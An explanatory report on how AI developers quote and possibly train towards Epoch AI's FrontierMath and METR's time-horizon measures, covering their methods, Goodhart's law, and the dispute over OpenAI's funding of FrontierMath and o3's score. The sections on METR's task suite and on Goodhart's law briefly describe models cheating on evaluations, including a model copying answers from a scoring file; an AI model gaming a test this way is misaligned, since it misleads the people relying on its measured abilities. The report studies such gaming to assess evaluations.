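# How AI developers came to use FrontierMath and METR time horizons as training targets and launch claims

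## What the two measures are and how a measure can lose its value

FrontierMath and the time horizon both measure what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the set and tests models on it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a given chance, usually 50%, of completing. Task length here means the time a skilled human needs. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether AI systems are acquiring dangerous abilities.

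Epoch AI created FrontierMath and METR created time horizons to track AI progress over years and help people forecast it. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now quote the scores when they release models, and they may also train models towards the abilities behind the scores. This gives forecasters reason to ask whether the scores are still a good guide to future progress, and outsiders reason to ask whether Epoch AI and METR are still neutral observers of the companies whose models they test.

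Most tests of AI models are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which a model's score is the share it gets right. A benchmark becomes less useful when it saturates, meaning that its scores no longer separate the best models. The METR researcher David Rein described how this usually happens in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview from September 2025. Models do badly on a new benchmark, developers improve them, and eventually the leading models reach full marks, or as near as the benchmark's own errors allow. A forecaster who wanted to cover a decade had to combine a series of saturated benchmarks and estimate informally how much harder each was than the one before. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, added that benchmarks were saturating faster and faster. FrontierMath delays saturation by using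 very hard problems. The time horizon is measured in hours of human work, a unit with no maximum, although any actual set of tasks limits how long a horizon it can measure.

### FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians write and vet FrontierMath's problems, which range from computation-heavy number theory to category theory. A typical problem would take a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest would take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The problems are grouped into tiers by difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1-3 as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Since a June 2026 revision to correct errors, Tiers 1-3 contain 295 problems and Tier 4 contains 43.

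A program marks the answers to FrontierMath problems. The model reasons about a problem, can run Python code, and then submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. It earns one point for a correct answer and nothing if the answer is wrong or if it uses up its allowance of one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) before submitting. Automatic marking makes the test quick to repeat on every new model, but it also limits what a score means, because a model that guesses the right number from a pattern earns the same point as one that could prove the result.

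Epoch AI has published only twelve of the problems and normally reports scores on the rest. Published problems and their solutions can end up in training data, and a model trained on an answer may recall it instead of working it out. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to unpublished problems that no other developer can see. Epoch AI keeps the solutions to some problems, called the held-out problems, from all developers, including OpenAI. The private part of Tier 4 has only 41 problems, so one more correct answer raises a model's score there by about 2.4 percentage points.

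### The time horizon

METR starts from a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks that a program can score. Version 1.1, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster takes about eight hours. In November 2026 METR added much longer, more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported.

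To set each task's length, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task against the clock. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. Rein says METR chose this because some people take many times longer than others, and the slowest would dominate an ordinary average. Where METR has no usable timings, someone with relevant knowledge estimates the length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians, reports that 29% of the task lengths in version 1.1 were estimated this way. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks, where the best models now work. When it released version 1.1, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks expected to take a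 person eight hours or more.

The testers also start each task unfamiliar with the project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to make a few real repairs to METR's own software. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and perhaps much less time for someone who knows the project.

Next the model attempts every task, usually six to eight times. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. Its staff also check suspicious runs for cheating, METR's word for a model raising its score by exploiting a fault in the test or using a disallowed method.

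Finally METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. METR (2026), in a research note on its modelling assumptions, gives the formula, which in slightly rearranged form is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the length of the task. The fit supplies the other two numbers for each model: *h*, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and *β*, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *h* is the 50% time horizon. Many tasks come in families of near-variants, so METR gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, which stops a large family from dominating the fit. The same curve gives the horizon for any other chance of success:

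$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In an invented example, three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 4 hours. The task's length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2 hours (the ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes). Two other tasks have lengths of 30 minutes and 8 hours. A model attempts each task ten times and passes eight times on the 30-minute task, five times on the 2-hour task and twice on the 8-hour task. The curve that fits these results has *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 1. The 30-minute task is a quarter of *h*, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%. The 8-hour task is four times *h*, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore 2 hours and its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. A second model with the same 50% horizon and a *β* of 2 would have an 80% horizon of 1 hour, because it succeeds more often on tasks shorter than its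 horizon.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks near that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of them, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also does not indicate how long a model works, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

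### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's second answer to saturation is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes its statistical model, which uses the same kind of curve as the time horizon but replaces the length of a task with the estimated difficulty of a whole benchmark. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Many AI models have taken several of the benchmarks, so comparing their scores shows which benchmarks are harder. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Nguyen and Fithian observe that the index has no everyday unit, which makes an ECI of 150 harder to picture than a two-hour task.

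### What developers do with the scores

A developer can use any of these numbers as a launch claim, a result it quotes when announcing a model to show how good the model is. It can also use them as evidence in a system card, the document it publishes with a model to report abilities, risks and safety tests, where a high score may count as a warning. Or it can make the score, or the ability behind it, a training target, which it deliberately tries to raise through training. A developer may also adapt a measure. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic built an internal version of the ECI from mostly unpublished benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

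A developer that quotes a score has not necessarily trained for it. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly, and mathematics and programming have many of them. A developer that wants a better programming assistant will therefore tend to lengthen its model's time horizon even if it isn't trying to. Rein told AXRP that METR chose software tasks partly because developers were already concentrating on them and partly because they are easy to score.

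Developers could still train for the measure itself. An online essay, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that one of METR's task sources has published a description of each of its tasks, and argues that a developer could lengthen a model's time horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests. Showing that a developer had done so would take further evidence, such as a model that does much better on METR's public tasks than on its private ones.

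METR made that comparison in March 2026. About 15% of the suite was public, and leaving those tasks out usually changed a model's 50% horizon by no more than 5-10%. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR had no other evidence on that point. METR thought the scores looked legitimate because nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems of a type that the model also does well on elsewhere. But the suite has so few long tasks that a handful of unusual results can move a horizon by hours, so the comparison is weak evidence of anything beyond such results.

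### Goodhart's law

The general worry about targets is known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A milder version is more useful for forecasting, namely that a measure tends to become less informative once people try to raise it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the real goal, from a strong one, under which it does damage. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by very large amounts.

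It also matters how the link between measure and goal breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms.

- Regressional: a score is ability plus noise, so whoever picks the highest score also picks good luck. A developer that tests twenty versions of a model and announces the best result will usually announce a figure that is slightly too high.
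- Extremal: a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. A curve that describes one-hour models well may mislead about a model that passes almost everything in the suite.
- Causal: the act of raising the measure cuts its tie to the goal. A developer drills a model in FrontierMath's answer format, and the score goes up while the model's mathematics stays where it was.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims works on the measure. A model under test finds the file where the scoring program keeps the answers and copies them.

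The four kinds of failure often occur together, but they call for different responses. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems in AI safety, treats regressional error as the easiest to handle, because a forecaster who knows how noisy a score is can lower it in advance. Extremal failure is harder to predict because the change is abrupt. METR warns on its own page that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the version 1.1 suite. Adversarial failure caused by the model itself used to be a theoretical concern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left it out of its experiments on the grounds that the models were too weak to attempt it. METR now has people check for it in every evaluation. A developer can also be the adversary if it knows that customers and investors will compare scores.

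### Level, ranking and trend

A measure can become less informative in several ways. A forecaster may use it to estimate a model's level (how capable it is now), to rank models against one another, or to follow the trend over time. The measure can become unreliable for any one of these uses while remaining reliable for the others.

The level is the least certain part of the time horizon. When METR moved to version 1.1, the new tasks cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, but the long-run doubling time stayed at about 196 days. ErnestScribbler (2026) found the same pattern in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which examined the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A plausible systematic error could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If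 every task is half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves, and on a logarithmic chart the trend line moves down but keeps the same slope. This is why Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single model's horizon.

That protection covers only errors that affect all models alike. The figure of 196 days also held steady partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. Measured from 2023 onwards, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when METR changed the tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, which makes the trend line too steep. Training towards the measure would also steepen the line if developers did more of it each year, and the chart would not show how much of the steepening came from that training.

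A smooth trend can also hide differences in how hard each gain was. Nguyen and Fithian accept that horizons have grown exponentially, but they find that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A longer horizon still means a more capable model, so this finding doesn't change how models rank.

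The ranking can become unreliable if a measure saturates, or if one developer trains towards it and its rivals do not. If all of them train towards it equally, the ranking may stay correct even though every score is too high. METR's suite was already close to saturation when Claude Opus 4.6 arrived in February 2026 with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even a poor estimate can be good enough to change a forecast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but still concluded from it that the January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

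### Neutrality, independence and accuracy

Forecasters and governments cannot easily repeat these tests, since the problems are private and the runs are expensive, so they have to trust whoever does the measuring. A measuring group has perceived neutrality if outsiders trust it to be impartial, whether or not it is. METR has had a good deal of this trust. The *New York Times*, which Nguyen and Fithian quote, called it "the world's informal A.I. umpire".

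A group that everyone trusts can publish a wrong number as easily as any other group. The curve-fitting mistake, for example, was METR's own.

A group's contractual independence depends on who its agreements allow to own the work, see it first, and withhold parts of it. Google DeepMind paid for the paper behind the ECI and some of its researchers worked on it, but Epoch AI holds full rights over the index, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. An outsider who knew those terms could still distrust the index because of Google DeepMind's involvement. The terms behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were more mixed. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that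 METR had found most informative, and METR disclosed this.

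## OpenAI's o3 launch and the funding of FrontierMath

OpenAI cited a FrontierMath score when it announced a new model, within six weeks of the benchmark's publication. Epoch AI had announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished problems. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and the best models at the time solved no more than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, which solved about 25%. The public learned the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but only in January that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

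### The launch claim

OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length before answering. It presented the model on a livestream titled "Early evals for OpenAI o3". Willison (2024) recorded in *Live blog* that the company offered early access only to safety researchers. A chart in the launch materials showed o3 scoring 25.2% on FrontierMath, compared with 2.0% for the previous best model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

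OpenAI had run the FrontierMath test itself, on a model that customers could not yet use, and Epoch AI had not verified the result. The livestream also included a score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Greg Kamradt, of the foundation behind the puzzles, appeared on the livestream to say that the foundation had verified that score.

Epoch AI posted a fifth version of its FrontierMath paper that day, with a new line thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark". The line left out who owned the problems and who could see them.

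### The January dispute

In January 2025 a contractor who had worked on FrontierMath complained on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who worry about AI risk, that Epoch AI had not told the mathematicians about OpenAI's funding. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and Epoch AI had asked them not to email the problems or write them in shared online editors. The contractor wrote that most of them believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

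Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in reply. Besiroglu confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Besiroglu also mentioned a set of held-out problems that Epoch AI could use to check OpenAI's results. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch AI was still developing that set, so it was not finished when OpenAI made its launch claim. Glazer believed OpenAI's figure but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

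The AI critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", as Meyer (2025) reported in *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*. Marcus wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained directly or indirectly on FrontierMath problems. Meyer asked the company a similar question but had received no answer by publication. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said on social media that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1.

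### What the contract allowed

Epoch AI set out the terms later that month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The technology investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached a deal with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the full set and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else.

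Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before the o3 launch.

The contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI, but Epoch AI was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. It told some of them and left many others unaware. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, later wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch AI had disclosed the funding only to contributors who explicitly asked, and called this a mistake.

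The verbal agreement was informal and narrow. Besiroglu described it as a promise about training, but a developer can make a benchmark a training target without training on its problems. Suppose a developer tests twenty unfinished versions of a model on the problems each week and keeps the highest-scoring one. The developer never trains the model on the problems but still uses them to guide its development. Several people raised this objection in the LessWrong discussion. Only OpenAI could have done this, because only OpenAI had the problems. McAleese's denial covered guiding development as well as training, which would rule this out for o3, but outsiders could not check the denial or the agreement.

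### The April retest

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath result for the model, about 10% (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI's launch figure for o3 was about two and a half times as high. The smaller o4-mini, released alongside o3, scored 15% to 19%.

In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI notes that it had no part in OpenAI's test and lists three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. It may also have allowed more test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on an answer. Finally, OpenAI used the 180 problems in the November 2024 version, while Epoch AI used 290 from February 2025.

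The change in the problem set cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If all 180 stayed in the larger set and o3 failed all 110 new problems, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16%. Even that drop would require the new problems to be far harder than the old ones.

Test-time compute probably explains more of the gap between OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10%. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, said on the livestream that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that roughly matched Epoch AI's, according to *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025). On ARC-AGI, o3 rose from 75.7% to 87.5% when it had about 170 times as much compute, and OpenAI (2025) said in its release post that o3's performance keeps improving the longer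 it can think. Epoch AI's test may have limited how long o3 could think. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold to one million tokens a problem because models kept running out, which implies an earlier limit of about 100,000.

OpenAI had also changed the model, tuning the released o3 for speed, Gülen reports. The foundation behind ARC-AGI tested both versions on its own puzzles and found the released one significantly weaker than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. This evidence is useful because both the test and the tester were different.

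The retest gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI trained on the problems. OpenAI had the solutions to roughly five in six of the problems that Epoch AI used in April, so a model that had memorised them should have scored far above 10%. A model that had memorised the solutions should also have scored far above 25% in December, when Epoch AI had not yet finished setting any problems aside. Neither result rules out lighter use of the problems, such as choosing between versions of a model by their scores, and OpenAI could have trained the December model differently from the one it released. A better check is to compare a model's scores on held-out problems with its scores on equally hard ones that OpenAI can see, as Epoch AI did for later models.

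Epoch AI also compared the scores that developers reported on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own tests of the same models from 2023 to 2025. Most scores agreed closely, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation was rare. GPQA differs from FrontierMath, though, because no developer owns it.

OpenAI most likely did score 25%, but with an expensive setup that it never sold in that form. Only OpenAI has the December model, so outsiders cannot confirm this. The figure was a poor guide to how well the o3 that customers received would perform, though it better indicated where models were heading. About a year later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in Epoch AI's own test, which by then had the larger token limit.

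### The complaint about neutrality

Even if the score was honest, critics objected to how OpenAI and Epoch AI had produced it, first because OpenAI paid for a test that would rank its own models against its rivals'. Epoch AI answers that problems of this quality are expensive to produce, and that working with industry sponsors gives a benchmark more impact.

OpenAI owned FrontierMath and had a copy of it, which no rival had. Epoch AI's response to concerns about this advantage is that it held out 50 problems. The economist Paul Romer considered this safeguard a sham. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he pointed out that OpenAI would still receive the questions and could pay other mathematicians, or even the people who wrote them, to solve them. He compared OpenAI to a rich pupil who sees every exam question in advance and hires help to prepare the answers.

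Romer is right that this was possible, but it would have required a deliberate and fairly large fraud, involving hired mathematicians who might have revealed it. Withholding solutions protects reasonably well against carelessness, such as an answer file ending up in the training data, but only weakly against a company determined to cheat. It also doesn't help rival developers, who could not study any of the unpublished problems.

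OpenAI then controlled when the public heard about its role. Epoch AI has conceded more on this point than on any other. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open about OpenAI's role, above all with the mathematicians. For the six weeks before the o3 launch, anyone who read that the problems were unpublished could reasonably assume that no AI company had them.

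OpenAI used o3's FrontierMath score to promote the model. Epoch AI replies that it didn't run the test and that Glazer had declined to vouch for the result. But Glazer declined only in January, a month after the chart had circulated widely.

Glazer and Romer also disagreed about OpenAI's motives. Glazer thought the company had no incentive to lie about its scores. Romer replied that Glazer was reasoning like a scientist, whose career would end if he were caught lying. In a market where one firm may end up with nearly all the customers, Romer argued, a false claim only has to hold up until the firm is too far ahead for its rivals to catch up. He predicted that Glazer would never get to assess o3 independently.

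That prediction was mostly wrong. Epoch AI tested o3 two days after its release and published a figure that embarrassed OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark. This is the best evidence in the episode that OpenAI did not control what Epoch AI reported. But Glazer had promised a test on problems that were new to OpenAI, and Epoch AI instead used the whole private set, most of which OpenAI could see.

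The conflict of interest is clear. Epoch AI has confirmed that OpenAI paid for the problems, owned them, had access that no rival had and could keep its role secret. Those facts would amount to a conflict even if everyone involved had behaved perfectly. To show that the score was false, a critic would need other evidence: training records that contain FrontierMath problems, logs from December that do not add up to 25%, or testimony from someone who worked on o3. Nobody produced any of these during the dispute.

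Epoch AI lost some trust, and Sevilla acknowledged in June 2025 that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". This matters most when someone uses the benchmark to rank developers, because a small lead for an OpenAI model might come from access that its competitors lack. It matters less when comparing two models from companies that have never seen the problems.

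### Epoch AI's funding and disclosure since

Epoch AI continued to work for OpenAI, which also commissioned Tier 4, a set of 50 problems finished in 2025. Epoch AI held out 20 of them, or 40%, compared with 17% of the original 300. It had promised in January to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. Its benchmark pages, such as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, now disclose OpenAI's funding and access.

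Sevilla promised more for new benchmarks. Epoch AI would own them and offer every AI company the same access, either by publishing them or by charging a fee. FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2026, follows this rule. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI is the sole owner and sells the programs that check solutions to anyone who wants them. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch, but its rivals can buy the same access, which they couldn't do with the original benchmark.

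Epoch AI went further with FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems from September 2026, and published both the problems and the code for running the test. It still had early access to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it included in the first results. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Epoch AI used over $220,000 worth of computing power on that model's attempts, but does not say who paid for it.

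Developers also pay Epoch AI to test their models. In July 2025, xAI paid it to test Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI disclosed the payment, said it had signed no confidentiality agreement, and published a score of 2% on Tier 4, noting that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems. These terms are much better than those of the original FrontierMath contract because readers could see who had paid when they saw the result.

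Most of Epoch AI's funding comes from grants and donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million since 2022 from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. A smaller grant of $70,000 in March 2025 was for improving FrontierMath. The page also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as past or present clients. OpenAI's two projects for 2026 are an audit of FrontierMath's data and the solution-checking programs for Open Problems. METR is also listed as a client, for a software engineering benchmark in 2025.

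Epoch AI now commits to disclosing all industry sponsorship and data access agreements. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence and whether it can publish the work, though it makes exceptions to publication for some government consulting. It also invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI shares, reasoning that gains would help it do more in a world where its work matters most. An outsider might see this as another conflict of interest, since Epoch AI's reports could influence opinion about the industry. Its funders page gives dollar amounts for most grants but none for its contracts with AI companies, so readers cannot tell how much of its income comes from the developers it evaluates.

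## FrontierMath scores in launches from 2025 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI kept citing FrontierMath scores after the dispute over o3. It reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had solved 40% of Tiers 1-3 and 15% of Tier 4, and in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had solved 98% of a corrected Tier 4.

Scores can rise this fast because a model has memorised problems, because its developer has trained it hard on mathematics, or because it has become more capable in general. A forecaster can't use memorised answers to predict how a model will do on new problems. Heavy training in mathematics does make a model better at mathematics, but it may then be much better at mathematics than at other tasks. A forecaster can treat FrontierMath as a guide to AI as a whole only if the model has improved in general.

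### The launch claims

The launch scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) and *GPT-6 Astra*. For comparison, the table also includes scores from Epoch AI's own tests of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. Version 2 is the corrected benchmark of June 2026, and its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

| Model | Date of score | Tiers 1-3 | Tier 4 | Version | Who ran the test |
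|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | December 2025 | 31.0% | 12.5% | 1 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 40.3% | 14.6% | 1 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | By January 2026 | 38% | 19% | 1 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | January 2026 | – | 31% | 1 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | – | 73.2% | 2 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | – | 83.0% | 2 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | September 2026 | – | 87.8% | 2 | Not stated |
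| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 97.6% | 2 | OpenAI |

The December 2025 figures look more reliable than o3's did. Each corresponds to a whole number of problems in Epoch AI's private sets at the time (90 and 117 out of 290 in Tiers 1-3, and 6 and 7 out of 48 in Tier 4). Those sets include the held-out problems, whose solutions OpenAI does not have, so Epoch AI probably marked at least some of the answers, although OpenAI did not mention it.

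The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that Epoch AI's own figure for GPT-5.2 on Tier 4 was 17%, or 8 out of 48. The extra problem is there because Epoch AI found in January that it had wrongly denied the model credit for one answer. For o3, by contrast, the launch claim had been two and a half times Epoch AI's figure.

The September 2026 figures are a little more favorable to the models because OpenAI gave each model's best score at any reasoning setting. On a test with only 41 private problems, picking the best of several runs can add a problem or two to the score.

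All the launch claims here are OpenAI's, and OpenAI also owns most of the FrontierMath problems. The rival scores in the table come from Epoch AI or OpenAI, not from launch claims by the companies that made the models. Epoch AI tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It also tested Grok 4 in 2025, with payment from xAI, and published the result itself. OpenAI published the scores of Anthropic's Claude models in a comparison table, which has no FrontierMath score for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

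OpenAI made its broadest claim for the scores in *Advancing science and math with GPT-5.2* (2025), which said that gains on benchmarks like FrontierMath reflect "not a narrow skill, but stronger general reasoning and abstraction". It said these abilities carry over directly into coding, data analysis and experimental design, and linked them to progress towards artificial general intelligence. At the Astra launch, OpenAI said less about what the score meant. It announced that Astra saturated Tier 4 and pointed to open maths problems the model had already helped solve.

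The Astra announcement also quoted Greg Burnham of Epoch AI: "end of one era, start of another". The remark is fair as a comment on AI in mathematics, but OpenAI printed it without context among customer testimonials, where a reader could easily take it as an endorsement from the organisation that tests OpenAI's models. That can make Epoch AI seem less neutral.

### Held-out and accessible problems

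Epoch AI's best check on whether OpenAI's access inflated the company's scores came in January 2026, when it tested GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2. According to *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's usual software kept timing out, so staff ran the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. The model solved 15 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems (31%), including four that no model had solved before. The previous record was 19%.

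OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 held-out problems (50%). Epoch AI found no evidence of over-fitting, which here means doing better on familiar problems than on equally hard new ones.

GPT-5.2 Pro failed 23 of the 28 problems to which OpenAI had the answers, doing much worse on them than on the rest. A model that had memorised the accessible solutions should have done better on those 28. This rules out the crudest suspicion, that OpenAI had simply trained the model on the answer file and the model could recall most of it.

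The gap is also odd in itself. Suppose that the two groups were equally hard for the model and that access made no difference. The 15 solved problems would then be a random draw from the 48, and the chance that ten or more of them came from the held-out group would be

$$P = \sum_{k=10}^{15} \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{28}{15-k}}{\binom{48}{15}} \approx 0.02$$

Each term is the number of ways to pick *k* solved problems from the 20 held-out ones and the other 15 − *k* from the 28 accessible ones, divided by the number of ways to pick 15 problems from all 48. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in fifty. Having the answers should not make a model do worse, so the held-out problems were most likely easier for it.

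Unequal difficulty weakens the test because it could hide a small benefit from access. If GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved only two of the accessible problems on its own, and something it learned in training let it solve three more, it would still have scored 5 out of 28. The benefit would not be visible in the score.

A better test would compare this split with one from a model whose developer had no access. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, or nine problems. If six of those were held-out, its ratio would match GPT-5.2 Pro's two-to-one, and the held-out group would look easier. GPT-5.2 Pro's results on the accessible group would look suspiciously good if Gemini 3 Pro had instead solved eight held-out problems and only one accessible one. Epoch AI announced the split only for GPT-5.2 Pro, and a comparison based on nine solved problems would be rough.

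Neither version of the test would detect a developer that used the accessible problems to decide what to work on. If OpenAI had checked which of the 28 its models failed and then trained them on more topology, the models would have improved on the held-out topology problems too.

During the January run, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving both, and updated the scores of several other models. In the June revision, it corrected another 12 and removed seven, so 19 of the original 50 had something wrong with them. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. The January split predates the revision, so if more of the faults were in the accessible group, some of the January gap came from wrong official answers.

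GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 out of 41 problems, which leaves little room for a gap between its results on the held-out problems, whose solutions Epoch AI had kept back, and its results on the rest. Even if all seven problems that Epoch AI removed in June were held-out ones, 13 held-out problems would remain, assuming that Epoch AI has not given OpenAI any more solutions since. Astra missed at most one of them, so it solved at least 12 of 13, or 92%. The same calculation is of little use for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, because it missed about seven problems, all of which could have been held-out ones.

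Anthropic's results are also evidence against a large benefit from access. Anthropic cannot see OpenAI's collection of problems and solutions, yet OpenAI's own table lists Claude Fable 5 at 87.8%, ahead of Sol at 83.0%. The Chinese journalist henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, gives Fable 5 a score of 90.2% without stating who ran the test. The two Fable 5 scores differ by one problem, 36 versus 37 out of 41. In the winter, Gemini 3 Pro had likewise solved one more Tier 4 problem than GPT-5.2. These leads are too small to rank the companies by, and access may still have helped OpenAI solve an occasional extra problem. But two rivals reached similar scores without it, so memorising cannot account for most of the rise.

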